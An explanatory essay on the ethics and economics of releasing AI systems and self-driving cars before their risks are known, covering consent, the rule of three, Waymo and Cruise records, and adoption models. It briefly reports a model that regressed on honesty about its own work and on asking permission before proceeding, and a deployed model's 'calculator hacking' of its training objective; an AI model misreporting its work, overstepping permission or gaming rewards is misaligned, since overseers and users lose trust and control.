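# The ethics of exposing current users to AI risk for the sake of faster learning

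## What it means to expose users to risk in order to learn

Developers of new technology usually release it before they know everything that is wrong with it. Drugs go on sale after trials too small to catch rare side effects, and AI companies ship models whose behaviour they can only sample. Developers can then fix the faults that emerge in use. Some developers, economists and safety researchers see this as a reason to release early, since a system improves faster in use than in a laboratory. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. The ethical difficulty is that the people who bear the risk are often not the ones who benefit from what is learned.

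The alternative is to hold the system back and keep testing. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less prone to laziness but had got worse at being honest about what it had or had not done and at asking the user's permission before pushing ahead with tasks. OpenAI knew about these faults, but a developer also has to allow for faults that no test has found. Waiting also deprives people of whatever the new system does better.

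In his work on the social control of technology, David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its social effects, but may be too entrenched to change by the time those effects are plain. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, uses this dilemma to argue for introducing new technology gradually and watching what happens. He calls a technology experimental when there is little operating experience with it, and regards its introduction as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone has planned it as one.

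Such an experiment involves three groups. First users are people who use a product while its makers are still discovering its risks. Later users use it after the makers have improved it with what they learned from first users. Bystanders, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car, are exposed to the product's risks without using it.

### Two arguments for releasing early

Advocates of early release make two different arguments and often shift between them. The argument from present benefit is that the system is already better for its users than whatever they would otherwise have, so they give up nothing and the learning is an added benefit. Supporting this claim requires a fair comparison between the product and its alternatives. The argument from later benefit is that gains to later users justify the losses the first users can expect. This is much harder to support, because advocates must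 explain why these people should bear the loss and give some assurance that the learning will happen.

Net risk is the risk of using the product minus the risk of the best alternative open to that person, after counting the benefits to that person. If a new drug seriously harms 2% of patients and the best existing drug, equally effective, harms 3%, the net risk is minus one percentage point, and a patient has reason to switch. The new drug's net risk is plus one point for a patient who can get a third drug that harms only 1%.

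Wendler (2006) set out this comparison for medical research on children in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*. The alternatives include not having the intervention, so the same treatment can pose a net risk in a country with good care but no net risk in a country without it. Wendler also asks reviewers to assess separately any group whose risks differ markedly from the rest. That matters for mass-market products, where a favourable average can hide a minority who are worse off.

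According to Wendler, ordinary medical care may not expose patients to any net risk, but research may expose participants to some if the risk is low enough. This is because the early studies that establish a safe dose typically offer participants no compensating benefit, and without such studies nobody could develop medicines for children. The argument that later benefits can justify present risks therefore has a respectable history. The Declaration of Helsinki, which *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* quotes, permits research on people only if the importance of its objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them.

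Medicine sets conditions on exposing research participants to risk. In *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, Steel (2026) starts from the standard ones. Researchers must minimise the risks and maximise the benefits. The net risk to any one participant must stay under a ceiling, however valuable the knowledge. Any remaining risk must be proportionate to the benefit for others. Steel proposes to measure proportionality as a ratio, the expected health losses of all participants divided by the expected health gains of everyone else, and to require a result of 1 or less.

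A hypothetical case shows how easily a study can pass. If 100 volunteers each stand to lose one day of healthy life, and success would give ten million people one day each, the trial breaks even with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Steel accepts this, arguing that trials with enormous numbers of beneficiaries can be proportionate even when they will very probably fail. This supports early product releases less than it may seem to, because the ratio rules out very little when later users vastly outnumber first users. First users then have to be protected by the ceiling on individual risk and by their consent, both of which Steel assumes are already in place. A popular AI model may also have millions of first users and a successor within months, which would shrink the imbalance in numbers that makes small trials look so favourable.

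### Research, practice and consent

Those protections have traditionally applied only to activities that count as research. *The Belmont Report* (1979), which a US national commission wrote after a series of scandals, is the classic statement of how research differs from practice. It defines practice as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. Departing from standard treatment does not in itself make a doctor's work research, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. An activity with any element of research requires review, even if it is also practice.

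A company that releases a chatbot to serve customers and then searches their conversations for faults is engaged in both practice and research. The commission's general rule would point towards review, but the commission was writing about biomedical and behavioural research, and in a footnote it expressly declined to set policy for social experimentation. Its definitions still help separate the two arguments. A release justified by present benefit resembles practice, and one justified by later benefit resembles research, whatever the company calls it. The commission also had a historical reason to care who bears the burden of research. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, research subjects were mostly poor ward patients, while the improved care went mainly to private patients.

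The commission identified three elements of informed consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should disclose the procedure and its purpose, the risks and expected benefits, and the alternatives, and should tell people that they may ask questions and withdraw at any time. The commission suggested that a research subject may need to know more than a patient does, because the subject takes on risks that his or her own care does not require. Researchers also have a separate duty to make sure that people understand the information, and this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. Consent is voluntary only if it is free of threats, excessive rewards and pressure from people in authority. A user who clicks through terms of service has perhaps received the information, but may not have understood it or had a realistic option to refuse.

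This model is hard to apply to new technology, even when the developer is candid. Van de Poel notes that the information a rational person would want may not exist yet, because some of the risks are unknown. It may also be impossible to identify everyone affected, and requiring individual consent would give each of them a veto over a technology that benefits many. He therefore replaces individual consent with a set of conditions: people receive information, a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and those subject to it can influence and withdraw from it.

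Bystanders are the hardest case. Steel, in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), points out that US research rules set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent. Some ethicists find this hard to reconcile with the moral equality of participants and bystanders. Steel replies that ordinary life is full of small risks that nobody consents to. A driver imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian he passes. If he stays at home, he very slightly raises the chance that his floor collapses on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour each had a veto, he could be forbidden both to drive and to stay at home. Steel holds that a community in a democratic state gives its permission through its laws. This seems right for small and familiar risks. It is less convincing for a technology that lawmakers have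 not yet considered, because its risks may be legal only because no law addresses them.

Another test in medical ethics concerns what is already known. A doctor who knows that treatment B is better than treatment A should not assign anyone to A. But researchers usually have a hunch when they begin a trial, and the first few results will favor one treatment or the other. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called an exact balance of evidence "theoretical equipoise" and thought it too fragile to be useful. He proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which is genuine disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better, even if the individual investigator has a firm preference. On this view, a trial is ethical if that disagreement exists at the start and the design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will resolve it.

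Freedman was answering, among others, the statistician Paul Meier, who had suggested that most people would willingly give up a modest expected gain to learn something of value. This is the mildest form of the argument from later benefit. Freedman called such proposals "counsels of desperation" and doubted that enough patients, especially very ill ones, would be so altruistic. Product releases often fail to meet part of his own standard, that a trial should be able to resolve disagreement among experts. Experts may well disagree about whether a new AI system is safer than the old one, and a general release with no comparison group may not reduce that disagreement, even after a year.

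### What testing can miss

Developers need to learn from users because tests cannot find every fault. To see why, suppose a harm occurs at a true rate p, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

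If n independent uses produce no observed harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley.

| Uses with no harm seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harms per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
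| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model that answers a thousand test questions perfectly could still fail many times on its first day of use.

The bound can also easily lead people to overstate the risk. It is the highest rate that is plausible given the record, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them as estimates in later decisions, and recommend using all the available information instead. Someone who reads 3/n as the expected rate of harm could keep a good product off the market. The bound also requires a record that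 would have captured harms if they had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed people.

Even a million clean uses may not provide enough evidence about a harm. The rule assumes independent uses, and some harms build up over months with the same person. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that developers of AI companions and advisers need evidence about sustained use, since tests of single outputs cannot support claims about it. The rule also applies only to a harm that somebody has thought to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) addressed failures that nobody has thought of by estimating the chance that the next session will produce a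 new kind of failure. This is like estimating, from the animals seen so far, how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. They tested their method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. Many such failures would be trivial, but 10% is a lenient standard.

Release may not be the only way to learn what current tests miss, because tests keep improving. Jones and colleagues measured how close each test query came to producing a bad answer, even when it produced none, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. Their forecasts of misuse at 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write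 the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Their predictions of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. However, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training objective, and the released model produced 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. The method doesn't expose users to the new model during testing, but it depends on conversations from earlier users.

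### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a car, a drug or a chatbot. The first is whether anyone had good grounds, at the time of release, to expect the first user to benefit. The answer depends on the odds at the time, since a patient whom a drug injures may still have made the best choice available. If the answer is yes, present benefit can justify the release, at least as far as users are concerned. If it is no, the justification depends entirely on later benefit, and the remaining questions become more pressing.

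It matters whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it. For users, agreement means that they had information they could understand and a real chance to refuse. For bystanders, it can mean at most that a legitimate public body agreed on their behalf.

Van de Poel's first condition for a responsible experiment is that no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge remains. A developer that exposes users to risk meets this condition only if it could not reasonably have learned the same thing more safely. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Ethical Considerations in Accelerated Approval* (2015), raised the same concern about accelerated approval, which lets a drug go on sale in the US before its maker has proved that it benefits patients. He argued that learning in the clinic is noisier than learning in trials and exposes more patients to harm.

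Another question is whether anyone enforced the follow-up studies. A company that studies its product before release pays for the research. After release, London noted, patients and insurers bear the costs of learning, and a company already selling its product has less reason to finish the promised studies on time.

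## Self-driving cars: the case for putting imperfect vehicles on the road

The best-known argument for early release is about self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90% of crashes. Replacing drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone could prevent many of those deaths, so delay leads to more deaths even if the first self-driving cars on sale still make mistakes. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), who worked at the American research organisation RAND, estimated how many more. Their example of early release started in 2020, so some of their assumptions can now be compared with what happened.

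### The RAND forecast

Kalra and Groves modeled US road deaths over several decades. Their inputs include how quickly drivers switch to autonomous cars, how quickly those cars improve, whether people travel more as a result, and whether conventional cars also get safer. They compared allowing sales once autonomous cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that they examined 500 scenarios, and that early release saved more lives in the near term in most of them and in the long term in all of them.

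The same article compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, and they account for 80% of miles after only 30 years, but they save just 580,000 lives by 2070.

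Assuming that 37,000 people a year would die in crashes without autonomous cars, and that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, a rough calculation shows that early release saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow.

| Release policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020 at 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
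| 2035 at 90% safer | 530,000 |
| 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, with no improvement | 90,000 |

If the early cars never improved, waiting until 2040 would save more than four times as many lives as releasing them in 2020. The forecast therefore depends on improvement after release. RAND expected that improvement to come from driving, reasoning that the cars' software learns from new roads and weather and that small test fleets with safety drivers gather this experience slowly. The 2035 row checks that reasoning by assuming developers could have reached 90% by 2035 without any customers. Early release would still have saved more lives, because people would have started switching sooner, but its lead would have shrunk by about a third.

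Kalra thought the right point for regulators to allow the cars was "probably somewhere in between" when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and had been an engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. Google's project later became Waymo, which now cites the RAND study on its website to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

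### Safer than whom?

The RAND study supports releasing imperfect self-driving cars if they already benefit their first users. Even its most permissive policy requires a car to be safer than the average driver, so first users as a group can expect to gain from the start. The study does not support releasing a car more dangerous than the drivers it replaces so that later users can benefit from what it learns.

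Some first users could still be worse off. If a careful driver with half the average risk switches to a car that is 10% safer than average, her risk rises by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.9 times the average. A reckless driver with twice the average risk would see his fall by 55%, from 2.0 to 0.9. If both switch, their combined risk falls from 2.5 to 1.8. The people around the careful driver are also worse off, to the extent that her driving was protecting them.

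The careful driver gains only if the car is more than 50% safer than the average driver. RAND's stricter policies would protect her, but its 10% policy would not. If careful drivers bought the cars first, deaths could initially rise even though the cars were safer than the average driver. A seller could reduce this problem by telling buyers which drivers the comparison covers.

### What test drives can show

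In an earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock gave a reason to doubt that anyone could identify a car that was 10% safer. American roads see 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

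Even that would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement at the usual 95% confidence level. The same formula gives roughly 51 billion miles for the 10% improvement in the later RAND study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. They wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence came in.

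This weakens the 10% policy considerably. A regulator could not have confirmed from road deaths that a car met the standard, so some of the cars it approved might have been worse than human drivers. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Large improvements can also be detected much sooner than small ones, which is why Waymo's record is informative.

### Waymo's record

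Nobody has sold a car like the one in RAND's early scenario, which consumers could own and which would drive itself everywhere. Waymo instead runs driverless taxis in a limited number of cities. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. This city-by-city rollout is closer to the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

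Over that distance Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas (about 3, compared with 58 expected at the human rate), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and human crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts any crash that injures someone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. Without that adjustment the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

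Waymo compares its cars with a human average that includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, which Streetsblog USA (2026) considers far too low a bar. At Waymo's level of performance, however, even a careful driver with half the average risk of an injury crash would be safer. Her risk would fall by 64%, to 18% of the average. The net risk is harder to judge for a passenger who would otherwise take a train or a taxi. Waymo says that no public data would allow a comparison with taxi drivers, and that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, since human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

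Waymo's cars may well have improved with use, as RAND expected, but the company's published crash figures are not good evidence of it. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, at 220 million and again at 271 million. The reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but these percentages are based on very few crashes. All these figures are cumulative and combine every version of the software, so they cannot be used to tell whether the newest version is safer than the one before.

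The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. The IIHS result makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's safety record as marketing, although the researchers had to make many judgements about which crashes to count.

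Crash rates don't include all the harm self-driving cars can cause. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, for example, the patient may be harmed without a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency crews. *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles.

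Putting Waymo's cars on the road has revealed faults that the company has had to correct, as advocates of early release predicted. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). But corrections do not always work. In November, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA uses these queries to check whether an earlier recall solved the problem.

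### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla instead sold driver-assistance software to ordinary customers, who had to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. In October 2020 it began giving selected customers a test version of its most advanced system, Full Self-Driving, and by late 2022 it was offering the system to any buyer in North America. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the human remains responsible. IIHS notes that supervising such systems is monotonous, which can make drivers less attentive, and that many people trust the systems too much. Comparing the software with human drivers therefore leaves out the risk that comes from the two working together.

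NHTSA investigated Tesla's simpler system, Autopilot, for almost three years. When it closed the case in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

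Juries have disagreed about who is responsible. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it one-third responsible for a 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone when his car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. Unlike the driver, she had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

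Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, harmed a bystander and then withheld information about it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and California officials said the company had not initially shown them that part of the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

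This was much like the backlash Kalra had feared, although the concealment did as much as the crash to cause it. IIHS attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise between 2021 and 2024, but cannot say whether that rate is high because Cruise did not disclose its mileage. Regulators eventually punished Cruise, after a pedestrian was badly hurt and the company misled them.

### What companies must report

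NHTSA has required these companies to report crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order, and it loosened the rules in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag or strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. Previously, they had to report some of these within one day. For driverless cars, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and they must file monthly reports on some lesser crashes, including those with property damage likely to exceed $1,000. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing.

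NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and that companies usually call immediately about notable crashes. The Cruise case is a reason to be cautious about relying on those calls. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the reporting programme but objected that the new version does little about underreporting.

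The bigger gap is in mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems may also go unreported, because most of the cars are privately owned and the maker may never hear about the crash. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, and IIHS found no other company that does. The IIHS president said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

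The order is also temporary. In late 2025, NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule before the order was due to expire in April 2026, Mondaq reported. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for another three years. The administration is separately developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements could set a standard for release, but researchers would still need mileage to find out whether the cars met it in use.

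### People who never chose the car

Robotaxi passengers can choose another ride, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can avoid the cars only by staying off the streets. Waymo's figures suggest that they benefit anyway. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and 9 that injured cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 93 and 65 over the same mileage. If those figures are right, the average pedestrian has little reason to object to a Waymo replacing a human driver. But this record did not exist when the service began, so pedestrians then had to rely on the judgement of the company and its regulators.

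California's permits for driverless cars are an example of the public approval that van de Poel proposed as part of a substitute for individual consent. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The commission had legal authority, but the people of San Francisco bore the risk, and city officials opposed the decision because robotaxis had obstructed fire crews. The permits did, however, let the state take every driverless Cruise car off the road at once when it learned that Cruise had withheld details of a crash, which individual consent forms would not have allowed.

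Tesla needed no comparable permit to sell its driver-assistance software. Under US law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and California's permit rules for autonomous cars did not cover a system that a human had to supervise. Public authorisation for the risk to Benavides Leon therefore amounted to little more than general permission to drive a car. That is a weak substitute for her agreement, because no public body had judged that particular risk acceptable.

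The usual reply, made by Steel, is that ordinary driving also imposes risks without consent. If driverless cars were banned, pedestrians would still face human drivers they never agreed to. This is a good reply when a driverless car replaces a more dangerous driver, and it still holds if driverless cars add some traffic. At Waymo's reported injury rate, more than five robotaxi miles could replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes increased.

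The reply is weaker for a car that is only slightly safer than average, because it could replace careful drivers and raise the risk to the people around them. The reply also depends on someone having measured the new risk and compared it with the old one. Waymo has published enough for outsiders to attempt that comparison. The federal data are not sufficient to make it for Cruise or for the driver-assistance systems on millions of private cars.

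## Economic models of deploying early, waiting or testing small

RAND's forecast favoured deploying self-driving cars early, largely because RAND assumed that the cars would improve with driving. Economists who model the release of AI disagree about a similar assumption. Some assume learning by waiting, in which time, tests and research reveal harms without wide use. Others assume learning by doing, in which harms become known only through use. Four recent proposals differ mainly on this point.

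### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A sector that has already switched may then be unable to switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

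In the model, if a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it less likely that one will ever come. As the estimated risk falls, the planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best total outcome for society, can let more sectors adopt the technology, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

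Their example begins with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and their formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a faster-growing technology would do more damage and a short delay gives up little compared with the larger future gains.

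Taken literally, this assumption means the planner learns whether a technology is dangerous during years when nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption might teach something, and leave the study of experiments in a few sectors to future work. Their conclusion that firms adopt too quickly depends less on how people learn, since it follows from firms bearing only part of the damage. One remedy they propose is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar the riskiest ones from adopting until a set date.

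Waiting also helps only if somebody uses the time well. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In Gan's scenario, which uses judgements from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a lab must cut the danger of its final model by a factor of about 57 to stay under a monthly limit on catastrophic risk. This would take about 17 months if the lab devoted all its computing power to safety research. If that research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no lab could keep to the limit and reach every milestone within a year of its original date. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator cannot know how much a pause would improve safety.

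### Learning by doing

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, accepts Acemoglu and Lensman's logic but doubts that society learns much just by waiting. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, for instance, but not how schools and students will adapt. If such harms can be discovered only through use, delaying deployment also delays learning about them, as well as the benefits.

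Gans (2024), a draft of the article, sets out a model with two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use. With probability µ it is harmful, in which case it also does damage d, greater than b. The planner chooses x, the share of full adoption in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the planner has a probability x of finding out before the second period, so full adoption in the first period would show for certain whether it is harmful. The planner multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ.

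Suppose that b = 1, d = 4, µ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. If everyone gets the AI in the first period, first users have a 70% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 3, so on average they expect to lose 0.2. If harm appears, the planner withdraws the AI and the second period is worth nothing. If no harm appears, later users gain 1. Later users therefore expect 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting. The total is:

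b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b = 1 − 1.2 + 0.63 = 0.43

Never releasing the AI gives 0, so the planner should release it to everyone, even though it will probably leave first users worse off on average. Setting the total to zero and solving for µ shows that release is worthwhile if µ is at most (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Without learning, the limit would be b/d, or 0.25. When µ is between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner releases the AI only because of what first users will reveal.

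### When nobody can undo the release

The result changes if people who start using the AI cannot stop. The planner's total is then:

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµx(1 − x)(d − b)

The first term is the expected payoff from releasing the AI to a share x now and to everyone later, if the planner learns nothing in between. The second term is the value of learning. The AI is harmful with probability µ, the planner discovers this with probability x, and the discovery saves the remaining 1 − x from a net loss of d − b each.

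With the same numbers, the best partial release reaches about 38% of users and gives a total of −0.07, while full release gives −0.38. The planner should now release nothing, even though the AI is no more likely to be harmful than before. A partial release is worthwhile only if µ is below about 0.29, and a full release only if µ is below about 0.15.

These limits follow from the payoffs, but they differ from those in Gans's 2024 draft. The draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the reversible limit, and its limit for irreversible release would allow a partial release at µ = 0.3, where the planner's total is negative. Neither problem changes his broader conclusion that, when release is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can lead a mildly pessimistic one to release a little. At µ = 0.2, for example, a planner who could learn nothing would release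 the AI to everyone, but one who can learn from use should start with about 69%.

In a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans opposed a pause in AI development but called for more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### Testing on a few users

Small experiments look unattractive in Gans's model because the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use, so a release to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing it. This assumption is about right for very rare harms. If a harm strikes one user in a million at random, it has a 63% chance of appearing in a full release to a million people and a 1% chance of appearing in a test on 10,000. But if it strikes one user in a thousand, the test is almost certain to include a case.

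In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that each additional user in a test adds less to the chance of producing information. In their model, a test on n users produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test on κ/4 users has a 50% chance of producing information.

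The model yields a two-stage rule. The regulator permits immediate release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms to users and everyone else. Otherwise the regulator limits the product to a test group, whose size balances the value of the information against the harm the test may cause. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

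Economists usually prefer to tax harm, and a tax on the damage a product actually does would work here if developers and regulators agreed about the risks. But a developer who thinks the risks are small expects a small tax bill and releases too widely. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but they would then have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. The regulator can limit the number of users without knowing what the developer believes.

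Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of testing before wider deployment. It shows that a company may limit a release voluntarily. In their economic model, developers also run tests without a regulator, but they test on too many people because they bear little of the harm and underestimate it.

Adding a good small test to Gans's example changes the results considerably. The last two rows of this table assume that testing on 10% of users would certainly reveal any harm.

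| Policy | First period | Second period, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, reversible | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Release to everyone, irreversible | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| Release to 38%, irreversible | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Test on 10%, reversible | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Test on 10%, irreversible for the testers | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

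The test is better than full release whether or not the testers can stop using the AI. In this example, how much a small group can teach matters more than whether release is reversible. A laboratory study that exposed no users would match the 0.43 from full release if it had about a 75% chance of detecting the harm.

The irreversible test works only if the developer can keep the AI from everyone outside the test group. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release more strictly, as a single decision with no second stage. Under that assumption a test has no value, and the regulator should permit products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

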